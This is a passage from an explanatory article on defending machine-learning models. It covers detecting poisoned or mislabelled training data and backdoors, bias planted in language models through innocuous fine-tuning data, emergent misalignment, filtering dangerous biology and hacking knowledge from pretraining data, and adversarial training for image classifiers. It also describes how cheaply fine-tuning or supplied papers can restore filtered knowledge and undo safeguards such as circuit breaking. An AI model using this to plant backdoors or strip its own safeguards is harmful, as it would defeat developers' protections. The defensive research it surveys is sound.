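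An attacker can also choose poison whose representations resemble those of clean images. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on sets of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The defence was given the affected class and could flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes it found none of the poisoned images, and in the best case it found almost half. Researchers have continued to adapt the method. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), for example, adapts it to models that work with computer code.

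### Finding wrong labels

Most wrong labels are honest mistakes, such as a clerk's typing error or a mix-up between two bank branches. *Confident learning* is a method for detecting such errors by comparing each example's label with the predictions of models that weren't trained on that example.

The bank could divide its records into five parts, train a model on four of them and use it to predict the probability of each label for the records in the fifth. It does this five times, leaving out a different part each time, so that every record gets a prediction. The threshold for each label is the average predicted probability of that label among the records that carry it. For example, if the average probability of repayment is 90% for records labelled "repaid", and the average probability of default is 60% for those labelled "defaulted", the thresholds are 90% and 60%.

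If the models give a record labelled "defaulted" a 95% chance of repayment, that is above the threshold for "repaid", so the bank counts the record as a likely error. A record labelled "repaid" with a 65% chance of default is also a likely error. Separate thresholds are useful because models are often less confident about one class than another. With a single cut-off of 90%, the bank would rarely find a defaulter mislabelled as "repaid". The counts also show which mistakes are most common, which may help the bank find the cause.

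This works better when fewer labels are wrong. If the branch with the reversed code supplied 5% of the records, the models would learn the correct pattern from the other 95%, and the reversed labels would stand out. If it supplied half, the models would learn from contradictory records and predict close to 50% for everyone, so the method would find few of the wrong labels.

Some flagged records are correct. People with few debts sometimes default, and a bank that deletes all such cases will underestimate its risks. Having someone check the flagged records against the original files is safer.

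Confident learning isn't a reliable defence against backdoors, even when the poisoned examples have wrong labels. If there are ten false records for loans of 7,777 euros, each of the five models trains on about eight of them and may learn the trigger. If it does, the records left out appear to have the right label.

### Voting among models trained on separate data

A developer can also limit the effect of poisoned examples without finding them. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training data into $k$ separate parts, train one model on each part, and let the models vote on every prediction. A hash of each example determines its part, so adding or removing one example affects only one part and changes at most one vote.

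Suppose a bank trains 101 models this way. For a certain applicant, 70 vote to refuse the loan and 31 vote to approve it. If an attacker adds 19 records and each one turns a different model, the result is 51 to 50 and the bank still refuses. With 20 it could be 50 to 51. Apart from a small adjustment for ties, the number of additions or removals that a prediction is certain to withstand is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{\text{votes for the winner} - \text{votes for the runner-up}}{2} \right\rfloor$$

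where the brackets mean rounding down, here from 19.5 to 19. Altering an existing record counts as two changes, since it amounts to removing one record and adding another.

This is a mathematical guarantee, so it holds however the poison is designed. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that it also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger doesn't fool a model trained on clean data. But it doesn't ensure that the prediction is correct, and each model learns from much less data. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results for CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. The last column gives the number of added or removed training images at which half of the test images are still classified correctly, with a guarantee that their classifications won't change.

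| Dataset | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |

Digits are easy enough to classify that 3,000 models, each trained on about 20 images, still do well together, although each one alone is right only about half the time. On CIFAR-10 the method loses much more accuracy. It reaches 70%, far below the 92–93% of Tran and colleagues' ordinary model, and protects against only nine images. Splitting the data further reduces both accuracy and protection, because the individual models become so inaccurate that they no longer agree.

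If the attacker can change labels but not images, the developer can get much better results by having every model learn general features from all the images but use only its own part of the labels. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, this version had an accuracy of 89.02% and withstood 392 changed labels.

A guarantee against 250 poisoned documents would require at least 500 language models, even if they all agreed. Training them need not take more computation than training one model of the same size on all the data, because each reads only 1/500 of it. But with 260 billion tokens in total, each model would get 520 million, enough for 26 million parameters by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Each would be much weaker than a single 13-billion-parameter model, and the developer would have to run all 500 for every answer. Voting is also hard to apply to free text, because good answers rarely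 have the same wording.

Later work improves on this only somewhat. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger guarantees by using each example to train several models. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if its conjecture is true, the original method is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence when it uses the most data-efficient learning method. Any other defence would then improve on it by at most that factor, though this could still matter in practice.

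### A bias spread through the whole dataset

Most of these detectors look for a few examples that differ from the rest, so they don't help if the poison is a faint bias in nearly all the examples. Draganov and colleagues had one language model write short, ordinary answers for fine-tuning another, with a slight bias towards Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. They then removed every answer in which they could detect the target of the bias. The resulting datasets seemed only to teach a model to be concise. One example answers a question about converting 15 degrees Celsius with "59°".

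Models trained on these answers still picked up the bias. When researchers asked them in various ways for a favourite, they often named Reagan, which models trained on clean answers almost never did. The bias even passed from Google's Gemma 3 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, an unrelated model.

The researchers then tried 11 defences that work on the data, including a control that removes a random tenth of the examples. Some were unrealistically strong. They gave one language model a full description of the attack and its target and had it filter the data, and they had another paraphrase every answer. They also trained a classifier on samples of the actual poison. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target after training on data processed with some of these defences.

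| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Language model informed of the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Rewriting every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

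Each percentage comes from 50 questions, so differences of a few points may be chance. None of the defences worked for all four targets. Rewriting the answers weakened the bias considerably for every target except the UK, and the classifier removed it completely only for Stalin. The word-frequency screens and the language models that judged the answers flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, about the same share as they flag in clean data.

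In this experiment, unlike in Souly and colleagues', success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as one with 4,000 and 6,000. The trigger probably explains the difference. Souly and colleagues' backdoor depended on a phrase that is absent from clean text, so clean examples did little to counteract it, much as the ordinary loan records did not change $u$. A general bias has no such trigger, so every clean answer to an ordinary question pulls the model back towards normal behaviour, and the outcome depends on the ratio of poisoned to clean examples.

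*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that models trained on 6,000 examples began to behave badly, even on unrelated questions, once somewhere between 25% and 75% of the examples were incorrect. A pattern inside the model linked to this behaviour became active when only 5% were incorrect, before tests of the model's answers showed anything wrong. Developers who can look inside their models might be able to use this pattern as an early warning.

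The two kinds of attack therefore suit different attackers. Someone who can only post on public websites might manage to plant a few hundred documents containing a trigger. An attacker who wants to create a general bias would probably have to supply a large part of a fine-tuning dataset, which is more realistic if the developer gets the whole dataset from one outside source. It then helps to know who made the data and which model wrote it, since inspecting the text may turn up nothing.

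Other recent work suggests that checking the data is not enough. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training examples can pass an automated monitor and still make a small model behave badly. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report in *Homeopathic Learning* that poison can seem harmless on its own but become effective when a developer mixes it with clean data.

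A developer can also question the trained model before releasing it. Draganov and colleagues asked models with the pro-Reagan bias direct questions, such as what their favourite thing was, and a language model judging the answers flagged a problem every time. However, it also flagged a problem in 30% of cases with a clean model, and direct questions worked much less well on models whose bias appeared only after a trigger.

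## Removing dangerous knowledge from training text

To keep dangerous knowledge out of training data, developers have to select text by subject, which they call *data filtering*. A detector for poison or wrong labels is not designed to flag a genuine virology paper, even one that could help someone make a virus more infectious.

The usual alternative to filtering the text is to let the model learn everything and then train it to refuse dangerous requests. The knowledge stays in the parameters, which matters most for *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download. A user can fine-tune such a model until it stops refusing, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Methods for removing knowledge from a finished model have generally failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. If the model never learned the subject, a user who wants the dangerous knowledge has to teach it,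 which takes suitable data as well as computing power.

### A keyword list and a classifier

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. The filtering was meant to keep the models from learning about biological weapons. In place of truly dangerous instructions, they used published science on related topics, such as the genetics of viruses.

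The filter has two steps. First, a program searches each document for terms from a keyword list, which a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on the unwanted topics. About 91.6% of the searched documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training data. This step is fast because searching for words takes little computation.

A classifier then scores each remaining document by how likely it is to contain the unwanted knowledge, and the developer removes those that score above a threshold. A news story about contaminated lettuce, for example, might mention pathogens and toxins and still pass. The researchers trained the classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips and used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

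However, they didn't use both steps everywhere. Training used 500 billion tokens of general web text, followed by a final stage of 50 billion tokens with more instructional and specialised material. The table shows how the two main filtered models differed.

| | General web text | Final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Strong filter | Keyword list only, 8.4% of documents removed | Keyword list only, 9.4% removed |
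| Weak filter | Keyword list only, 8.4% removed | Keyword list and classifier, 5.0% removed |

In the final stage, the classifier cleared nearly half of the documents that the keyword list had flagged. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. They repeated some of the remaining text when training the filtered models so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

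The standard test of a model's dangerous knowledge is a set of multiple-choice questions with four options, but always picking the longest answer gets 46% of them right. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that never shows the model the options together and instead compares the probability it assigns to each one. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. They showed no measurable loss on tests of unrelated knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension, though such tests might miss subtler effects of removing 8% of the documents.

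### Retraining and retrieval

The researchers then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on the same 24,453 documents. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, over ten times what the best existing methods for already trained models could withstand.

One of those methods, *circuit breaking*, trains a finished model so that harmful text produces scrambled internal representations, while harmless text produces the same ones as before. Its effect quickly wore off when the researchers fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological weapons. Fine-tuning the filtered models on the same articles made no difference. This resistance is useful even when nobody is attacking, because companies often fine-tune open models for their own purposes and could remove a safeguard by accident.

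O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't very many, since an attacker who can run 100 can probably run thousands more. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the computing cost of one such run at about $50 and argue that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. That assumes the attacker already has a suitable dataset. The documents and test questions that O'Brien and colleagues used cost over $200,000 to create. A dataset of truly dangerous information would probably be harder to assemble, though how good it would have to be is unknown.

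An attacker can also put the missing information in the prompt instead of retraining the model. To test this, the researchers had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A model that can search the web might find such text by itself.

Circuit breaking helped here, because models with this defence did badly even when the prompt contained the answer. Adding it to a filtered model also improved protection against prompts full of worked examples and against direct manipulation of the model's internal representations. But every model failed when the researchers retrained it and then supplied the abstract. This included models with latent adversarial training, which attacks a model's representations during training.

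O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model may add little. I find this less convincing when the model can compare several papers and explain the difficult parts to a beginner.

The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology. They had a language model rewrite the documents with errors, some subtle and some glaring, and mixed the altered versions into the final stage of training. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because text that merely sounds like biology helps a model guess the answers to multiple-choice questions.

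### Filtering single tokens

Filtering out whole documents discards harmless text when only a few words are a problem, and it can miss a few dangerous sentences in a mostly harmless document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They tried to keep the models from learning medicine without making them worse at biology or anything else.

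This requires a label for every token. Rathi and Radford first ran sample text through an existing language model and used a *sparse autoencoder* to break the model's representations down into features that people can describe, such as one that responds to references to health. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, and required less evidence for the tokens next to it. This should label the whole phrase "insert the catheter" as medical, not just the last word.

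Labelling all the training text this way would have been far too expensive, so they trained a small classifier on the labels. It classifies each token using the words on both sides, because "virus", for example, may refer to a disease or a computer program.

Suppose a football report contains the sentence "The striker missed the final with a torn meniscus", and the classifier flags the last two words. A document filter would have to keep or discard the whole report. Rathi and Radford tried two ways to handle only the flagged words.

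With *loss masking*, the model still reads "torn meniscus" but doesn't learn to predict it. The loss for a passage becomes

$$L = \sum_i m_i\,(-\ln p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and $m_i$ is 0 for flagged tokens and 1 for all others. The flagged tokens add nothing to the loss, so no gradient step makes the model better at predicting them. They can still help it predict the words that follow, and it may learn something about their meaning that way.

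*Removal* also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder, so the words never appear in the model's input. The disadvantage is that the model has to learn from sentences with gaps.

Removal had the larger effect. With removal, the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models.

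The 7,000 figure is probably a rough extrapolation. If the number of training tokens rises in proportion to the parameters, computation grows with the square of model size, and the largest model used only about 900 times as much computation as the smallest. The 7,000 figure would then depend on a comparison with an unfiltered model smaller than any in the main series.

Other tests support this finding. The models trained on filtered tokens scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one model answered a medical question by writing that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". The models scored slightly worse than normal on biology, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

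Removing a model's knowledge of a subject doesn't necessarily stop it from recognising questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. After token removal, the model refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents did worse, refusing ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones. Telling familiar words from unfamiliar ones may be enough for this task, but it doesn't allow finer distinctions, and the filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease.

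When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can flag more tokens as a precaution, but this also makes the model worse at everything else.

### What an attacker needs to restore the knowledge

The 7,000-fold figure compares models trained from scratch, but an attacker starts with a finished model that has already learned grammar, chemistry and much else. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers a filtered model needs to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered one.

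They also tried to make this harder. They removed the most medical documents, amounting to 20% of the training text, but kept the most medical quarter of those for another purpose. After every 50 normal training steps, the model takes one step on these documents in the opposite direction:

$$\text{new parameter} = \text{old parameter} + c\,\eta \times \text{gradient}$$

The plus sign makes the loss on medical text go up, and $c$ sets how strongly. Glarou and Jaggi's training software calculates its steps in a more complicated way, but the principle is the same. The normal steps in between repair most of the damage to other subjects. The table gives the results for models with about 1 billion parameters.

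| Method | Medical tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| DETER | 2.09 million |

DETER multiplied the attacker's work by about 20 and barely increased the loss on general text. The model got somewhat worse at biology, but less than with token filtering.

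But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, and an attacker could collect that many from a few hundred medical papers. The advantage over token filtering on medical questions also disappeared by the end of a longer attack.

These figures look much worse for document filtering than O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million tokens, but the two experiments measure different things. A model can probably get better at predicting medical papers by learning only their style and vocabulary, whereas answering questions about viruses requires specific facts. The models and filters also differ, so we can't tell from these numbers how long any given filter would remain effective in practice.

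Maiwald and colleagues found a similarly small loss in performance for protein language models. These models learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, and biologists use them for tasks such as predicting what a mutation will do. They could also help someone design a more dangerous virus, so developers of several such models have left viral sequences out of the training data.

The researchers trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation between the models' predictions and the measured effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 with a filter that removed all proteins labelled as viral. On other proteins, predictions improved with size by practically the same amount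 with and without the filter.

The average hides large differences between viruses. At 3 billion parameters, most of the loss was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. For the family that includes influenza, the correlation fell by only 0.018, so the filter had almost no effect for one of the more worrying groups.

Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored the lost performance at every model size. The cost rose with model size, but fine-tuning the largest model took only 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip, or $47 to $79. Viral sequences are available in public databases, so a shortage of data would do little to slow down an attacker here, though it might in O'Brien and colleagues' case.

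### Hacking data in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that released the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, is one of the few developers to publish a comparison for a leading model. It said it did not want to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

Moonshot used its own test, in which the model has to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code and a short hint, and succeeds if it can run code of its choice within three attempts. A version trained without the filtering solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. Filtering cancelled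 about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

The stage at which Moonshot filtered may explain part of this. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company removed security-related material from mid-training data and from reinforcement learning. Mid-training data is selected text that a model reads late in its training, much like the final stage in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, so the company apparently didn't repeat the original pretraining. The model therefore probably retains what K3 learned about security from its first trillions of words.

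Hacking is also harder to separate from useful skills than virology is. Moonshot kept its general programming tasks, and a model that is very good at finding bugs to fix them can often exploit them too. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists such closely connected skills as an open question for data filtering.

The released model is still good at hacking. It did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, in three simulated computer networks that the UK AI Security Institute had built to test this skill, according to the institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

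### Facts and attitudes

Filtering has worked less well against toxic language and a general willingness to help with harmful requests. In two earlier studies, models trained on text without such material were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour after safety training than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues ran further attacks on the models from one of these studies and found that the filtered versions did not consistently resist retraining better than the unfiltered ones.

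They hypothesise that precise facts come from a small number of documents. A model is unlikely to work out a particular laboratory procedure that its training text doesn't describe. Insulting someone, however, takes no special knowledge, and the necessary words occur in novels, news reports and arguments about football. Examples of abuse may even help a model recognise what to avoid.

Attitudes can also spread through text that doesn't mention them, as in Draganov and colleagues' experiment, so a filter that searches by subject would miss that text. Filters for toxic language can remove harmless text by or about minority groups.

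The distinction between facts and attitudes doesn't fully predict whether filtering will work. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has worked for whole areas of science but less well for narrow topics within them. They also mention a study in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Results are hard to compare because developers rarely publish how much text they removed or how they chose it.

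### Filtering for quality

Developers use quality filters, which remove repetition and bad writing, to make a model better overall, while they use safety filters to make it worse at one subject. Results about one kind of filter therefore don't automatically apply to the other.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, question whether quality filters are worth using when computing power is plentiful. They applied five common filters to a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, and the strictest kept only 2.1% of it. They then trained models of various sizes on the unfiltered sample and each filtered version, repeating the text many times. Filtered text gave better results with little computation, but for models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered sample eventually gave better results than all five filtered versions.

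Sufficiently large models coped surprisingly well with strings of random letters added to their training text. They even improved with extra documents whose words were in random order, presumably because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared close together.

Mohri and colleagues predict that not filtering a full 240-trillion-token archive could become the best choice once training uses around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. That is roughly 40 million times what each of O'Brien and colleagues' models needed, so the prediction goes far beyond anything they tested.

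The researchers measured general performance, not dangerous knowledge, so their results don't show that safety filters fail. A large model's ability to learn from scrambled text suggests that a safety filter has to be thorough, because the model may learn more than expected from fragments the filter misses. The results also suggest that the harmless text a safety filter discards could be worth more to a developer with a lot of computing power but not enough data.

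### What the developer gives up

The main drawback of a safety filter is that it also removes useful knowledge. Doctors and vaccine researchers use information about how viruses infect people, and a model trained without it can't help them with it. Even a perfect classifier would not solve this, because the same paper can serve both harmful and beneficial purposes.

Filtering also removes harmless documents by mistake. The keyword list in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment flagged one document in twelve, and surely far fewer than that deal with anything dangerous. Using the classifier on all the text would have kept many of the harmless documents, at the risk of letting through more of the dangerous ones. Keyword lists also have to be adapted for other languages, and they don't work on images.

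A company that runs its model on its own servers could restore some of the removed knowledge for approved users only. It could connect the model to a database of sensitive papers. The filtered model's ability to use text in its prompt is an advantage here. The company could also train the filtered model further to produce a second, more knowledgeable version for these users. Rathi and Radford expect this training to be reasonably cheap for a developer, who still has the removed text.

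A filter that removed too little is harder to correct. Casper and colleagues warn that the developer may notice the mistake only at the end of a long training run and have to train the model again from scratch. Small trial models can reveal some mistakes earlier, but they may be too weak to show the dangerous ability. For this reason, Rathi and Radford had to test their filtering on medical knowledge instead.

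## Adversarial training for image and other classifiers

Checking and filtering the training data doesn't protect a model against adversarial examples. Researchers have studied these mostly with image classifiers, because it is easy to measure how much an altered image differs from the original.

### Why small changes can flip a decision

Suppose a simple classifier decides whether a handwritten digit is a 3 or a 7. The image has 28 × 28 pixels, so the model has 784 inputs, each a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each brightness by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability, much as the bank's loan model does with its single input.

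An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.1 brightens every pixel with a positive weight and darkens every pixel with a negative one. Each change is small, but all 784 push the score in the same direction. If the weights have an average size of 0.05, the score rises by

$$784 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 3.92$$

This calculation ignores pixels that are already fully black or white. If the score was −2 before the attack, the model gave the image a 12% chance of being a 3. The attack raises the score to 1.92 and the chance to 87%.

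Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. With weights of 0.05, they typically move the score by only about 0.14, because their combined effect grows with the square root of the number of inputs. A model can therefore classify grainy photos well and still misclassify a photo that was deliberately altered to fool it.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument and tested it on a linear classifier that distinguishes 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%, although people can still read the altered digits easily.

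A neural network has no single weight for each pixel, but the gradient of the loss with respect to the input serves the same purpose. The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) changes every pixel by the full allowed amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

This takes only one gradient computation. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, but that explanation is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the networks tested were less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. So the calculation above, which is exact for a linear model, is at best a rough guide to a deep network, although FGSM works on both.

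### Training against the worst allowed change

A developer first has to decide which attacks the model should withstand and describe them in a *threat model*, which states what an attacker is assumed to know, control and want. For images, researchers usually assume that the attacker knows all the model's parameters and wants the model to give any wrong answer. The most common limit on the attacker, written $\ell_\infty$, caps the change to each pixel. Another, $\ell_2$, caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

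The limits depend on what the classifier is used for. A loan applicant can ask for a different amount or move money between accounts before applying, but probably can't alter the bank's record of a past default.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the aim of adversarial training as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

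Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct label and $S$ for the set of allowed changes $\delta$. The maximum is the largest loss an attacker can cause on one input. Training searches for the parameters that minimize the average ($\mathbb{E}$) of this worst-case loss.

Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large network, so developers approximate it with *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which takes several small steps instead of one big one. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues allowed each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, to change by up to 8. They used seven attack steps of size 2. One training step on one image goes as follows:

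1. **Start.** Add a random change of up to 8 to every pixel. One pixel might go from 120 to 123.
2. **Step.** Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and move every pixel by 2 in the direction that raises the loss. The pixel goes to 125.
3. **Project.** If a pixel is now more than 8 away from its original value, move it back to the limit.
4. **Repeat.** Step and project until there have been seven steps. The pixel goes to 127 and then to 129, which projection reduces to 128.
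5. **Update.** Take an ordinary gradient step on the parameters, using the altered image and its correct label.

The next time this image comes up, the parameters have changed, so the developer has to attack it afresh.

PGD could in principle miss changes that cause much higher loss. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but the losses were very similar. Another gradient-based attack therefore seems unlikely to do much better, although the experiment can't rule it out.

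Adversarial training also requires a large enough network. Very small networks that could learn to classify digits with ordinary training gave the same answer to every image when trained against PGD.

### The cost, and cheaper variants

Each attack step needs a gradient computation, and so does the update. Training with a seven-step attack therefore takes about eight gradient computations per update, where ordinary training takes one. The exact factor depends on the implementation. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the factor at nine for a ten-step attack, perhaps because an attack step doesn't need the gradients for the parameters.

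*Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) avoids most of the extra computation in adversarial training by using each gradient computation twice. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for both the parameters and the image, so the method updates both together. It repeats this on the same batch of images, for example, eight times, so that the attack can build up. To compensate, it goes through the whole dataset only an eighth as often, which keeps the total computation close to that of ordinary training.

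With eight repeats, the model classified 86% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, and between 46% and 47% under each of four attacks. With two repeats, the figures were 91% and about 34%. *Fast is better than free* (2020) reports that the method still took over 10 hours on CIFAR-10, where ordinary training can take minutes, and two days on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photos.

The "fast" variant uses FGSM's single large step but starts from a random point within the allowed range. Each update needs two gradient computations.

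During single-step adversarial training, a model can suddenly lose all its resistance to PGD while becoming almost perfect against the one-step attack it trains on. Researchers call this *catastrophic overfitting*. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), plain FGSM training ended with 0.00% accuracy against a stronger attack, compared with 50.48% for ten-step PGD training. A single step finds the most damaging change to an input only if the loss rises roughly in a straight line across the allowed range. The model can lower its training loss by learning a function that bends sharply within that range, so that the large step produces an input it classifies correctly while smaller steps still find one it misclassifies.

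A random start helps because it shortens the average change, which makes the straight-line approximation more accurate. But the same paper found that it no longer prevents the collapse when larger changes are allowed. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start only delayed the collapse, from the 20th pass through the training data to the 70th. Anyone who uses the fast variant should test the model with a multi-step attack during training and stop when its accuracy against that attack drops.

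### Progress since 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on an equal mix of ordinary digits and digits altered with FGSM. Its error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and it also made slightly fewer mistakes on ordinary ones. When it misclassified an altered digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

Mądry and colleagues found, however, that networks trained with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) had no real resistance to projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks when the allowed changes were large. Their own PGD-trained network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 95.2% for an ordinarily trained network. Its accuracy fell to 45.8% on images altered with a 20-step PGD attack. Accuracy depended heavily on the attacker's knowledge, and was 86.0% when the altered images were made using an ordinarily trained copy of the network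 instead of the network itself.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced TRADES, which lets the developer choose how much ordinary accuracy to give up. They start from the fact that a model fails under attack in two ways. It can get the original image wrong, or it can get it right but so narrowly that an allowed change tips it over. The TRADES loss has a term for each:

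$$L(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{x'} L(f(x), f(x'))$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second measures how much the model's output $f$ differs between the original image $x$ and an altered version $x'$, regardless of the correct label. A larger $1/\lambda$ puts more weight on consistency. The table shows the effect on accuracy.

| $1/\lambda$ | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, attacked | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, attacked |
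|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 99.4% | 91.1% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 99.3% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 99.2% | 95.7% |

On CIFAR-10, moving from the first row to the last nearly doubles accuracy under attack but lowers accuracy on ordinary images by almost ten points. On the easier MNIST digits, the choice makes little difference.

Much of the later progress came from more training data. CIFAR-10 is small, so researchers use image generators to produce millions more images in the same style. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used up to 50 million generated images, and Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues also replaced the usual convolutional network with a transformer, the kind of network behind most language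 models.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests published models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The table compares accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each pixel can change by about 8 out of 255. Wu and colleagues ran AutoAttack themselves, and the other figures are from the leaderboard.

| Model | Ordinary images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
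| TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| *Better Diffusion Models* | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The best of these models still misclassifies a quarter of attacked images, on a dataset of tiny pictures with ten classes. On CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, the top model on RobustBench correctly classifies 42.67% of attacked images, and Wu and colleagues reached 44.07%. These averages can also hide differences between classes. For example, a model may resist attacks on pictures of ships much better than on pictures of cats.

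### How far more data and computing power help

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, then fitted formulas that predict the loss from model size, the amount of data and its quality. The formulas helped them plan the training budget for their record-setting model. The formulas also predict that accuracy under attack will level off at about 90%, and that matching human performance would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. That is hundreds of millions of times what their best model needed, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024.

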